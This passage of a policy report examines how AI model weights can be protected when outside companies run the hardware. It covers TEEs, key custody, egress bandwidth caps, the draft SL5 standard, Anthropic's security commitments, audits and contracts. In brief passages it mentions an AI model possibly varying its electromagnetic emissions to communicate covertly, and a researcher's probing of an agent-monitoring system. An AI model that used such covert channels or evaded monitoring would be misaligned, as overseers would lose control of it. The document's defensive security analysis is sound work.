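A TEE protects a program from the rest of the machine but does little against someone who takes over the program, as the NEAR AI breach illustrated.

### Who holds the key

The most convenient place for the key is the cloud provider's own key service, in an account that belongs to the model's owner. Such services often support attestation already. But a policy setting determines who may decrypt the weights, and anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account can change it. The provider might also be able to change it, in which case encryption would not protect the weights from the provider.

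The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps with a different provider. A thief who controls the account where the weights are stored then can't change the key service's rules. But the owner has to build the service securely, get the attestation checks right, and connect the service to the servers over an outside network.

A third possibility is to create the key inside the TEE and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 report on weight security as effectively requiring this at SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to withstand state hackers. This is hard in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage and lose the key when they restart.

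If an owner is mainly worried about an outside operator and has the engineers to run its own key service, doing so looks like the best compromise at present, because the key and the machines are then at different companies. Smaller firms may do better with the provider's key service, because a badly built one of their own could be less secure.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key wherever it is held. For the riskiest models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. That could work for a small group of servers that load a model and then run it for weeks. In a very large cluster, where hardware fails every day, the service would rarely be offline for long.

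### Where the weights are still readable

The weights are readable inside the TEE during use, and a large model needs a TEE on its AI chips as well as on the server's main processor (CPU). Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how this works on a graphics processor (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, and hardware firewalls block the host's operating system and the cloud's administrators from reading it. The CPU's TEE encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its protected region after its security components have checked the environment.

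In this arrangement, the CPU's TEE also handles the readable weights, so a flaw in either chip's protection could expose them. If the AI chip could obtain the key by itself, the CPU would only pass along encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe both designs. They also describe an older one that they admit is "not airtight," in which an unprotected AI chip is attached to the CPU's TEE.

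The largest models are also spread over many chips, and data moving between those chips needs its own protection. The white paper doesn't analyze those connections. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a chip doesn't fully clear its memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what remains.

**Training is the largest gap.** Unless training also takes place in a TEE, the weights are readable for weeks or months on every machine involved. Encrypting the checkpoints protects them only from storage staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copies as soon as the finished model is ready for use. *AI Security Priorities* found that current work on confidential computing concentrates on running models, and called for designs that cover training and fine-tuning. Even if every other copy is well protected, one forgotten backup could expose the weights.

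### Machines that nobody can log in to

Most companies restrict administrators with rules about who may log in. A stronger approach is to build machines with no login for the operator's staff, so that a bribed or deceived employee has no access to sell or give away.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched its Nitro System in 2017 on this principle. AWS says no person or service at the company can access customers' data while it is in use on Nitro servers. Its staff can't log in to the underlying machines or read customers' content through the interfaces they use to manage them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS has put the guarantee into its service terms. Anthropic has a particular interest in this promise because it relies on Amazon's data centers for Project Rainier.

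Nitro keeps AWS staff out of a customer's systems, but the customer's own administrators can normally still log in. A customer who wants to shut them out too needs something like Nitro Enclaves, AWS's version of a TEE.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is meant to exclude Apple's own staff. Apple introduced it in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too complex for an iPhone or Mac. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists its five requirements:

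- **Stateless computation:** the service uses a person's data only to answer the request and doesn't keep it.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technology, and not just company policy, has to enforce the promises.
- **No privileged runtime access:** staff get no special way in while the service is running, even to fix a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker shouldn't be able to single out one user's requests.
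- **Verifiable transparency:** outsiders can check the software that the service runs.

Until June 2026, Apple ran Private Cloud Compute only in its own data centers and on its own chips. Apple then announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the work would run on Google Cloud. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), the Google version uses NVIDIA's confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX protection on the CPUs, and Google's Titan security chip as the starting point for checks on each machine. Carroll reports in a trade publication that Apple keeps an inventory of the hardware that it can verify cryptographically, and retains control over software verification.

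This is probably the most prominent example of a company running AI on another company's machines while trying to keep the operator out. But Apple designed it to protect users' requests, and none of the five requirements concerns weights. NVIDIA describes the models as custom-built by Apple and Google with technology from Google's Gemini models, so hiding the weights from Google may not have been a goal. A developer who wanted to hide a model from its host could use much of the same hardware but would have to add the key release described above.

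### What outside reviewers could check

AWS commissioned the security consultancy NCC Group to review Nitro in late 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes this as an architecture review focused on specific security claims about Nitro's programming interfaces. AWS quotes the conclusion: "As a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps" that would compromise those claims.

The words "as a matter of design" limit the finding, because a reviewer can confirm that a design contains no login for staff without confirming that every server in every AWS data center matches it. The review is also four years old, and Amazon has since filled whole data centers with new AI chips. Still, NCC Group addressed whether the operator's employees have any way in, which is what a model's owner would want to know.

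Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) describes the company's controls over the "provisioning system" for Private Cloud Compute, which, judging by its name, prepares machines for service. Ernst & Young examined Apple's statements about security, confidentiality and processing integrity for the year ending April 30, 2026. Apple announced the move to Google Cloud more than a month after that period ended, so the audit doesn't show how well the controls work on machines that Google has run since then.

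Apple also invites independent researchers to look for faults. Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* (2026) reports rewards of up to $1 million for serious vulnerabilities. Google Cloud says the host software it developed with Apple is open source so that outsiders can check it. This scrutiny can continue after an auditor has left, and researchers depend on the company for payment only if they find something. It works much better for software that researchers can download than for what happens inside a locked building they can't visit.

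### How far AI chips have come

NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing, and *AI Security Priorities* lists AMD and Amazon chips among the other hardware that developers can work with today. The most detailed public criticism of the current generation is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force. This nonprofit wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

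According to the draft standard, Blackwell's memory isolation and its checks on code depend on a TEE in the host's CPU. An owner therefore has to trust two chips, often from different companies, and a serious flaw in the CPU's protection could expose the weights on the GPU. The three kinds of hardware under Apple's service also do different jobs, so Google's security chip can't make up for a failure of the CPU's isolation.

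Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to stay secure even if an intruder controls the host. Each chip would have its own identity key, set during manufacturing, and would control which parts of its memory the host can read. It would run only signed code, encrypt its links to other chips, and resist tampering. Weights would arrive encrypted from their source and would be decrypted only inside the chip. Their draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research project, as evidence that an AI chip can offer confidential computing without trusting the CPU.

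Ordinary customers can't add these features later. Chipmakers need years to develop them and must include them before finalizing a design. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise AI developers to negotiate with chipmakers early and to test a sample of chips on delivery, for example to confirm that the host can't read protected memory. They say it is an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

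These sources are less independent than they look. Irregular, under its old name, co-wrote the white paper with Anthropic. Some of its staff co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, and its chief technology officer contributed to the SL5 draft. Irregular also sells security services to AI developers. The sources' agreement that AI chips need stronger protection is therefore weaker evidence than several independent findings would be, although the draft cites NVIDIA's own documents for its specific points about Blackwell.

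### Why physical access matters

A threat model sets out which attacks a product is meant to withstand. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. A chip can therefore work as advertised and still fail against someone who tampers with the hardware.

The exclusion is easier to accept when the owner runs the building, because the owner chooses who gets near the machines. If the operator employs the technicians, the excluded group includes people who handle the servers every day. The owner then has a technical guarantee against the operator's administrators, but must rely on the operator's hiring and supervision for everyone who opens a server.

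Tampering with a machine that is running or will return to service is a greater worry here than the parts technicians take away.

Physical access to one machine could also affect others, because attestation depends on secret signing keys stored in the hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from somebody who has extracted its key. The owner's key service therefore couldn't detect an extracted key from the signature alone. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips.

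An inventory like Apple's should help, because the key service can reject any machine that isn't on the list. The owner could also remove a server from the list whenever a technician opens it and put it back only after an inspection, though that would slow repairs. Escorts and locked racks can also reduce the risk if the people responsible for them do their jobs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list protection against physical attack among RAND's conditions for TEEs at SL4 and SL5. If the SL5 draft is right about commercial threat models, today's AI chips don't meet that condition by themselves, and the building and its staff have to provide the missing protection. Confidential computing can therefore reduce an owner's dependence on an outside operator, but it can't yet replace trust in the people on site for models that states want to steal.

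### Newer proposals

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes designing the whole facility around this problem, to run finished models at SL5. The plan divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. For the most sensitive components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that each component behaves as specified.

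RAND acknowledges that such a center would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These restrictions would rule out many commercial uses, since an AI agent that browses the web or works in a customer's systems needs a network connection, and developers update their software often. Restricted access also makes frequent repairs harder, so the operator would probably need spare machines and a small, carefully chosen staff. RAND recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which seems sensible.

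RAND says these centers can be built today with proven technology. But it also urges interested organizations to begin detailed design and prototyping, so the complete system remains untested. The plan also doesn't help a developer that has to train a model on rented servers.

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, took a smaller step in September 2026 with its Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose customers want to run a private model on their own infrastructure. As Pogorelec describes it, the developer signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the decryption key only if the customer's machine proves that it meets them. The machine first requests a single-use challenge, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The broker then checks that the signatures are valid, that no certificate has been revoked, and that the evidence is fresh. The developer can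 withdraw access later if conditions change, but that wouldn't recover a copy somebody had already made.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much less convincing because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite also use synthetic certificates, and the suite skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing the checks confirms that the standard's logic works as written, but a developer would still have to test the machines it planned to use.

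NVIDIA has proposed a similar arrangement in a reference architecture, a template that other companies can build from. The model's developer would keep exclusive control of the weights on a customer's premises, while the customer would control what data goes in and where the answers go. In both proposals, the customer is the outside operator. It may have more reason than a cloud company to copy the model, as well as unlimited physical access to the machines.

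### Deployed, demonstrated or only designed

| Approach | Status | Main limit for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage and in transit | Deployed widely | Doesn't protect weights in use |
| AWS Nitro | Deployed since 2017 | Outside review covered the design, in 2022 |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Deployed in 2026 | Built to protect users' requests |
| Confidential computing for leading closed models | In development | Gap between demonstrations and daily use |
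| Ascend-CC | Demonstrated in research | Not a commercial standard |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Demonstrated, according to OPAQUE | Public demonstration used no real chips |
| NVIDIA's design for customers' premises | Template | Customer has physical access |
| Self-protecting AI chips for SL5 | Draft requirements | Years of chip development |
| RAND's secure inference data centers | Designed | Few connections, fixed software |

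*AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to make confidential computing routine for running models. It also calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial." Companies still lack a common attestation format for chips from different makers and have trouble managing keys for very large numbers of machines.

There is little public information about how much money or computing time these protections take. Encrypting data as it moves between chips takes some computing time, but the amount depends on the model and the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* calls for systematic benchmarks so that companies can judge the trade-off. The clearest dollar figure in these sources is Apple's $1 million reward for finding flaws in its system, which doesn't show what the system costs to build or run.

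TEEs also make troubleshooting harder. An operator that can't look inside a TEE can't easily diagnose a fault there, and investigators can't easily examine it after a suspected break-in. *AI Security Priorities* lists both monitoring and incident response among the unsolved problems. Adding a special login for emergencies, as owners will be tempted to do, would restore the access that the TEE was meant to remove. A safer choice is to decide in advance which measurements and error messages may leave the TEE, and to replace a machine when those aren't enough to explain a fault.

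## Can limits on entry and outgoing data hold if an operator is compromised?

A cap on outgoing data can protect model weights even after an intruder has taken over the machines that hold them, if the intruder can't raise or bypass the cap. Rules about who may enter a data hall are less dependable, because they work only if people carry them out properly. Both limits are most useful where confidential computing is weakest, which is during training and against people who can open a server.

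### How long a theft would take

Suppose a model fills two terabytes. That is 16 trillion bits, and the shortest time in which anyone could copy it over a network is

copying time = file size in bits ÷ bits per second

At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the copy takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so an intruder could start late in the evening and finish before the morning shift. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

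A low cap is practical only because the text a model produces is tiny compared with the model itself. The table below roughly estimates how much legitimate work each cap allows, assuming five bytes per token and 50 tokens per second for each user, and ignoring network overhead.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy two terabytes | Answers the connection could carry at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 500,000 |
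| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 50,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 5,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 500 |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 5 years | 50 |

A research team that only needs text from a model could probably work within an outgoing data limit of one megabit per second. A popular public service couldn't, and any limit that let it run normally would also let a thief copy out the weights within days or hours. The service's owner would therefore have to notice the theft quickly.

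Whether 185 days is long enough also depends on how soon someone detects the theft. At one megabit per second, a thief could copy about two-thirds of the file in 122 days, Mandiant's median time to detection for espionage. In 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, the thief could copy it twice. Preventing even one full copy in that time would require a cap below about 0.47 megabits per second.

A cap can also help defenders notice a theft. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, explaining that unusual bandwidth use can reveal an attempt to copy weights, which its security systems can then block. It expected to eventually set the limits so low that a thief would find it very hard to finish copying the weights unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. Setting the limits had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving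 its systems, which is useful even if no one tries to steal a model.

No cap in the table would stop the theft of research secrets, which may fit in a few pages of code.

### Closing every way out

The calculation holds only if the cap covers every outgoing path. IAPS listed three kinds: the main network, the management networks, and covert channels. When an outside company runs the machines, the management networks are probably the easiest to overlook, because the operator's staff and monitoring programs use them every day for legitimate work. Capping the main network at one megabit achieves little if the BMCs have an uncapped connection to the operator's office.

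Caps on outgoing data also add up across sites. If an owner keeps copies of a model at 20 sites and lets each send one megabit per second, the sites can together send 20 megabits per second, or two terabytes in about nine days.

Who controls the cap on outgoing data matters just as much. If the cap is a setting on a router that the operator administers, anyone who takes over the operator's accounts can change it. A device that only the owner can configure is safer, and a connection whose hardware can't exceed the cap is safer still. Even then, the operator's technicians may be able to reach the cables, and a portable drive bypasses the network. The cap therefore also needs strict rules about entry.

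The cap also restricts the owner's transfers. A finished model has to reach the sites that will run it, and checkpoints may need a backup elsewhere. An owner could open a faster route for each approved transfer, but that route would need the strongest protection.

Training one model at several sites is harder to reconcile with a cap on outgoing data. The sites regularly exchange corrections to the weights, and a full set contains one number per weight, so it can be as large as the model. One uncompressed exchange would take over four hours at a gigabit per second and half a year at a megabit per second.

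### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues designed the defenses in their draft (version 0.1, March 2026) to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. They assume this attacker will get past some of the defenses, so they put several limits around the weights.

The first is isolation. The network on which a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models would have no connection to any outside network. The machines on it that read the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves," each inside a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities could not connect directly to one another.

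Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave, and anything too large for the cap would have to leave on encrypted physical media. The cap is meant to limit the loss even if monitoring fails to detect the theft. To stay under it, a developer could keep programs that use a lot of data inside the enclave, or remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that must leave.

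The draft also proposes putting the enclaves' machines in shielded racks to block covert channels. The racks would weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Without this shielding, a state might pick up secrets from a machine's emissions. The draft also raises the possibility that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary those emissions to communicate.

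Only software that the organization has tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively. Experiments written by AI models would run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges.

The rules for people depend on five sensitivity levels, which reflect how close a job comes to the weights, with weight custodians at the top. Sensitive operations on weights or their encryption keys would need two people, at least one of them a custodian. The draft calls for enforcing this technically, for example by dividing a secret so that neither person can act alone. This is stronger than requiring two people to be in the room, a rule the NSA found hard to carry out.

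Only custodians could enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and the employees ranked just below custodians, would need a custodian to escort them throughout, and everything they did would be logged. Visitors would enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors and could not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Under these rules, a support worker couldn't photograph a screen in the protected areas with a phone, as one at TaskUs allegedly did.

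Vetting would start with a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The top two levels would add interviews with the candidate and references, and custodians would be screened again every 13 months. From the third level up, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. Linwei Ding would have broken such a rule with his undeclared companies, but he lied when Google asked about other work, so enforcing the rule would have required someone to check his answers.

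### What would change for monitoring and repair

These rules would end most remote administration by outside companies. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, for example, could not send its readings out of an SL5 network. The owner would need a local version or its own staff to watch the machines.

Staff could still work remotely from offices on the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues allow for such offices, even in San Francisco, if they meet the data center's physical requirements and connect through two encryption devices from different suppliers. An MSP could in principle run such an office, but it would have to build and guard a secure room for staff who now work at ordinary desks.

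The strictest rules might not apply to building systems. The draft permits separate areas in the same facility if they have no network path to protected information, so a cooling contractor could perhaps keep its remote access to equipment there. But cooling has to respond to the heat the servers produce, so data about that heat would have to reach the cooling system without connecting the two networks. The draft lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression among its open questions.

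An isolated enclave would make the owner much safer because attackers working over the internet, as in the ConnectWise and N-central cases, would have no direct route in. Someone who had taken over an operator's accounts would also need a person on site, tampered equipment, or malicious software that passed the owner's tests. None of these is impossible for a state, but each is slower and riskier than using a stolen password.

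Repairs would take longer, because someone would have to test and sign a new diagnostic script before a vendor's engineer could run it on a server in the enclave. An unfamiliar fault could therefore leave expensive chips idle during the review. However, the reviewers would have the time and skill to check the script properly, which Microsoft's digital escorts often lacked.

Escorts also add staffing costs. Keeping one custodian on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each. The wording of the two-person rule leaves unclear whether each vendor visit requires two custodians. If it does, round-the-clock coverage takes more than eight people before allowing for holidays and illness, and the two on duty could supervise only one repair at a time. An operator would probably keep spare servers and have technicians replace failed ones in batches.

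### What the authors leave open

The most important open question for outsourcing is whether private companies can vet people well enough. The law limits which sources private employers may consult. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest governments may need to help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. They also ask how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want.

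Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk *Security* that existing US government clearance processes are too slow for the AI industry. If clearance were required, a developer that depends on a cloud provider, its repair contractors and their subcontractors would need it for many people it doesn't employ, and a delay at any of those companies could hold up repairs.

It is also unclear who could credibly certify the building. The draft lets an organization's own chief security officer or site security manager do it, but raises the question of whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The doubt is greater at a rented site, because the landlord's security chief would have a commercial reason to approve the building.

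It is also unsettled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and the answer could decide whether landlords have any role. A developer could put an enclave in a colocation site if a room is enough, but couldn't share a building with other customers if the enclave needs all of it.

They also leave the size of the bandwidth cap for later, and they don't know whether encrypted connections between distant sites can withstand a state attacker. If those connections can't, large transfers would depend on physical media, and training across several sites might become impractical. Their only example of a workaround, which they describe as speculative, is for sites to exchange updates once a day on physical media. Couriers would then regularly handle data about as sensitive as the weights.

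### What Anthropic has committed to

Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former one from Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to its acknowledgments they do not necessarily endorse it. Anthropic's publications show in reasonable detail how far a leading developer is from what the draft describes.

Anthropic's current protections fall under its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, which involves more than 100 security controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, lists ten of the controls that protect weights. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, lists of approved programs, physical security keys, and a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten and didn't identify which six. The redactions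 are understandable because a public list of gaps would help attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether the limits on outgoing data cover every site and network.

| | SL5 draft | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies |
| Outgoing data | Hardware cap around every enclave | Egress limits, at undisclosed rates |
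| Networks | No outside connections | Segmented networks; prototypes of isolated ones |
| Software | Only tested and signed code beside the weights | Only approved programs |
| Access to weights | Two people, including a vetted custodian | Approval by two people |
| Outside companies | Continuous escort, with a log | ASL-3 at cloud partners too, according to an executive |

Anthropic does not claim to protect against sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use new chains of unknown flaws. It acknowledges that it can't reliably stop them and says no other frontier developer can either. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, and that a few had perhaps started on parts of SL4. Her estimate was based on her own dealings with the companies and is now a year and a half old, but Anthropic's statement suggests that developers still fall short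 of the highest security levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, commits the company to maintaining its ASL-3 protections or better ones. For models that could automate most AI research, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4, one level below the draft standard. Anthropic says it can't commit to following that recommendation if its competitors don't.

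According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from outside providers, some of which have less mature security than others. Anthropic also reasons that thieves will want the weights more as it closes easier ways to exploit its models, such as distillation.

### Does a cloud provider's technician count as an insider?

Anthropic broadened its policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new version excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, and defined sophisticated insiders as those who have standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

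A literal reading of that definition could cover many of an outside operator's administrators, including those who run the scheduler or the BMCs. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He had expected the excluded group to be perhaps 50 to 100 people, and thought that including the cloud providers would raise it to 2,000 or 3,000. Since the policy promised protection against corporate spies, he found it strange to exclude employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete in AI.

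Jason Clinton, a senior security executive at Anthropic, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every environment where the company deploys its models, including those of cloud partners. A colleague had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with *authorized* access to weights, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. The colleague couldn't explain why the policy was worded more broadly, but guessed that people who could log in to the same machines without authorized access to the weights would find it quite difficult to take them.

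Anthropic claims to be protected against an ordinary repair technician or BMC administrator at a cloud provider on the colleague's reading, but not on the literal one. On neither reading does it claim protection against a technician recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who is probably the biggest worry for an owner of valuable weights. Habryka was more concerned that a provider's executives would order a theft. He guessed there was about a 6% chance that they would consider it worth the risk within a year. The Anthropic employee thought this scenario unlikely at current levels of AI capability.

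In April 2026, dishonest contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed any weights. The contractors could use the model but apparently couldn't copy it, which is the intended effect of separating model access from weight access. Because they sought access to the model rather than its weights, the incident didn't test the limits on outgoing data.

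### Has anyone outside checked?

There has been some outside testing, but it covered other controls. In early 2026, a researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. These flaws are relevant because a hard cap matters most when monitoring fails, but they don't show whether the cap works.

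Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside review of its risk reports. It had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered the August report. Anthropic (2026) has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. These evaluators could provide much better evidence if their work includes weight security and they can visit the providers' sites.

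Developers can also set rules for what happens on a partner's premises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* requires partners that run hacking tests on its models to use isolated environments without internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model. These rules are meant to contain the AI being tested, so they don't protect weights stored at the partner's site. However, a similar requirement could cover a provider's management network.

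### Is isolation affordable?

The strongest doubts have come from people who want better security. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information common in US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thought few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center, and she wasn't sure that a developer could keep running models for users at SL5.

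The draft answers some of these doubts. With remote offices, engineers would not have to move, and if they could run experiments outside the enclaves, not all of their code would need review. The draft is also meant for a developer close to fully automating AI research. Such a developer would earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so cutting them off from the internet would cost it less than cutting off a public chatbot. Developers are not asked to work this way now. The draft aims for them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which requires starting early on buildings and chips.

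Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale and find out how much they would slow down work. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase from that month to September to focus on more immediate security improvements. It also said early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

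By October, Anthropic had become more optimistic, at least about running finished models. It had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, begun using some of the necessary controls, and planned to deploy isolated systems for running models "in the near future." The update gives no figure for the lost productivity and doesn't describe how complete the isolation will be. The company also set aside physical security controls to focus on other work, so the prototypes provide little evidence about escorts or the speed of repairs. Anthropic has since added data center physical security to a list of improvements it wants mostly finished by July 2027, as it builds more data centers of its own.

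The objection that the rules would delay training has the weakest answer, because the paper accepts that they may prevent training across several sites. If they do, a developer whose largest models need more power than one site can supply would have to choose between following the standard and training its next model.

Two-person control can also delay the response to an emergency. The NIST text the draft builds on tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. In an attack as fast as the one on ConnectWise's customers, waiting for a second approval before cutting off access would increase the damage. An owner can avoid most of this problem by requiring two people to grant access to the weights but letting either of them revoke it.

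## What do standards, contracts and laws require of outside operators?

Few of the rules that outside operators must follow mention model weights. Security certificates cover an operator's general practices. Contracts can require more, but most are private. Laws that mention weights apply mainly to developers, and operators are subject to laws that are mostly about keeping services running.

### What a certificate tells a customer

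Data center and cloud companies usually answer questions about their security with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate.

An independent accounting firm writes the SOC 2 report, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The operator describes its system and controls, and the auditor examines them. Every report covers security, and the operator can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report, the kind CoreWeave has, also covers whether those controls worked over a period of months. For example, the auditor might take a sample of employees who left and check that the operator closed their accounts on time. A Type II report lists the tests and any failures, so a customer should read the whole document.

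The operator decides which services and sites the audit report covers. It can also have the auditor exclude, or "carve out", subcontractors, as long as the report discloses this. A report on an AI host could therefore omit the controls at the cloud provider that runs the host's machines. Attackers got into Fireworks' development systems through such a provider.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. To get the certificate, an organization must show that it identifies its risks, decides what to do about them, assigns responsibility and reviews the results. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and an organization can leave out any it justifies as unnecessary. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. The certificate is usually a page or two long and gives much less detail than a SOC 2 report about whether each control worked.

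Neither kind of audit requires the auditor to try to break in, and both depend heavily on how the operator has described its system and risks. An operator that treats a leading model's checkpoints as ordinary customer data could probably pass both. The audits are still useful because a careful auditor should catch some of the most common faults in AI clouds, such as software that nobody has updated for years. They provide much less assurance that the operator could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

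### Standards for a different kind of data center

The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed SOC 2, ISO 27001, several sets of NIST guidance and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls in its gap analysis. It found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. They work well in the settings they were written for, and many of their controls also apply to AI data centers.

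The standards don't list weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, so auditors have little reason to ask about them. The industry also has no common terms for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering, which makes it harder to plan for them or compare reports. The usual methods of inspecting traffic and responding to break-ins are also poorly suited to training clusters.

The foundation proposes adapting NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls written for US government systems. The catalog includes a ready-made selection for high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most harm. The foundation recommends starting from that selection and documenting where the chip networks and management networks need substitute measures. A set of changes that fits a selection to a particular kind of system is called an overlay. NIST has already written a similar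 one for supercomputers, and Guo and Tomlinson report that people in that field received it well, though this is NIST's assessment of its own work.

An overlay would probably be quicker to write than a new standard, and operators that already follow SP 800-53 would only have to deal with the differences. But the foundation's analysis assumes one owner and one tenant, so an overlay based on it would give little guidance on how a landlord, a cloud provider and an MSP should divide the work.

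NIST's July 2026 draft has a similar gap. It leaves building systems, the supply chain and operating staff, where a model owner depends most on other companies, to a related project. The comment period closed on September 25, and NIST does not appear to have published a revised draft or the related work by early December. Even the final version would be voluntary for private companies. Guo and Tomlinson describe their paper as groundwork for later guidelines.

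The US government has been slow to produce these standards. Its AI Action Plan called for them in July 2025. Almost a year later, *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, noted that they had yet to appear. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the NIST draft as the response to the plan. Meanwhile, operators have been spending hundreds of billions of dollars on buildings that will be expensive to alter.

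### What a contract can add

A model owner can use a contract to ask for protections that no certificate covers. Leading developers and their hosts rarely publish their agreements in full, so past incidents are the best guide to which terms matter.

| Term | What an owner could ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Temporary logins for named tasks, with no standing access to weights | ConnectWise's backup program held the most powerful administrator role |
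| Customer-held logs | A live copy of the records of what the operator's accounts do | Ericsson traced its intruders to HPE through its own network |
| Audit rights | Permission to visit sites and test controls | Auditors found the NSA's unlocked racks by going to look |
| Subcontractors | The same duties in writing for every company in the chain | Attackers reached Fireworks through its cloud provider |
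| Breach notice | A deadline in hours that starts with a reasonable suspicion | Notion heard on November 2 about intrusions from October |
| Liability | A clear division of tasks and a meaningful sum | Clorox and Cognizant are in court over both |

Operators will resist some of these terms, sometimes with good reason. A cloud company with thousands of customers can't let all of them inspect its buildings, and each visitor near the machines adds a security risk. Such companies therefore tend to offer their SOC 2 report instead. A developer that rents a whole data center has more bargaining power and a better argument for sending its own inspectors.

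Governments can also require such contract terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires their contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. No equivalent law requires these rights for the owners of AI models.

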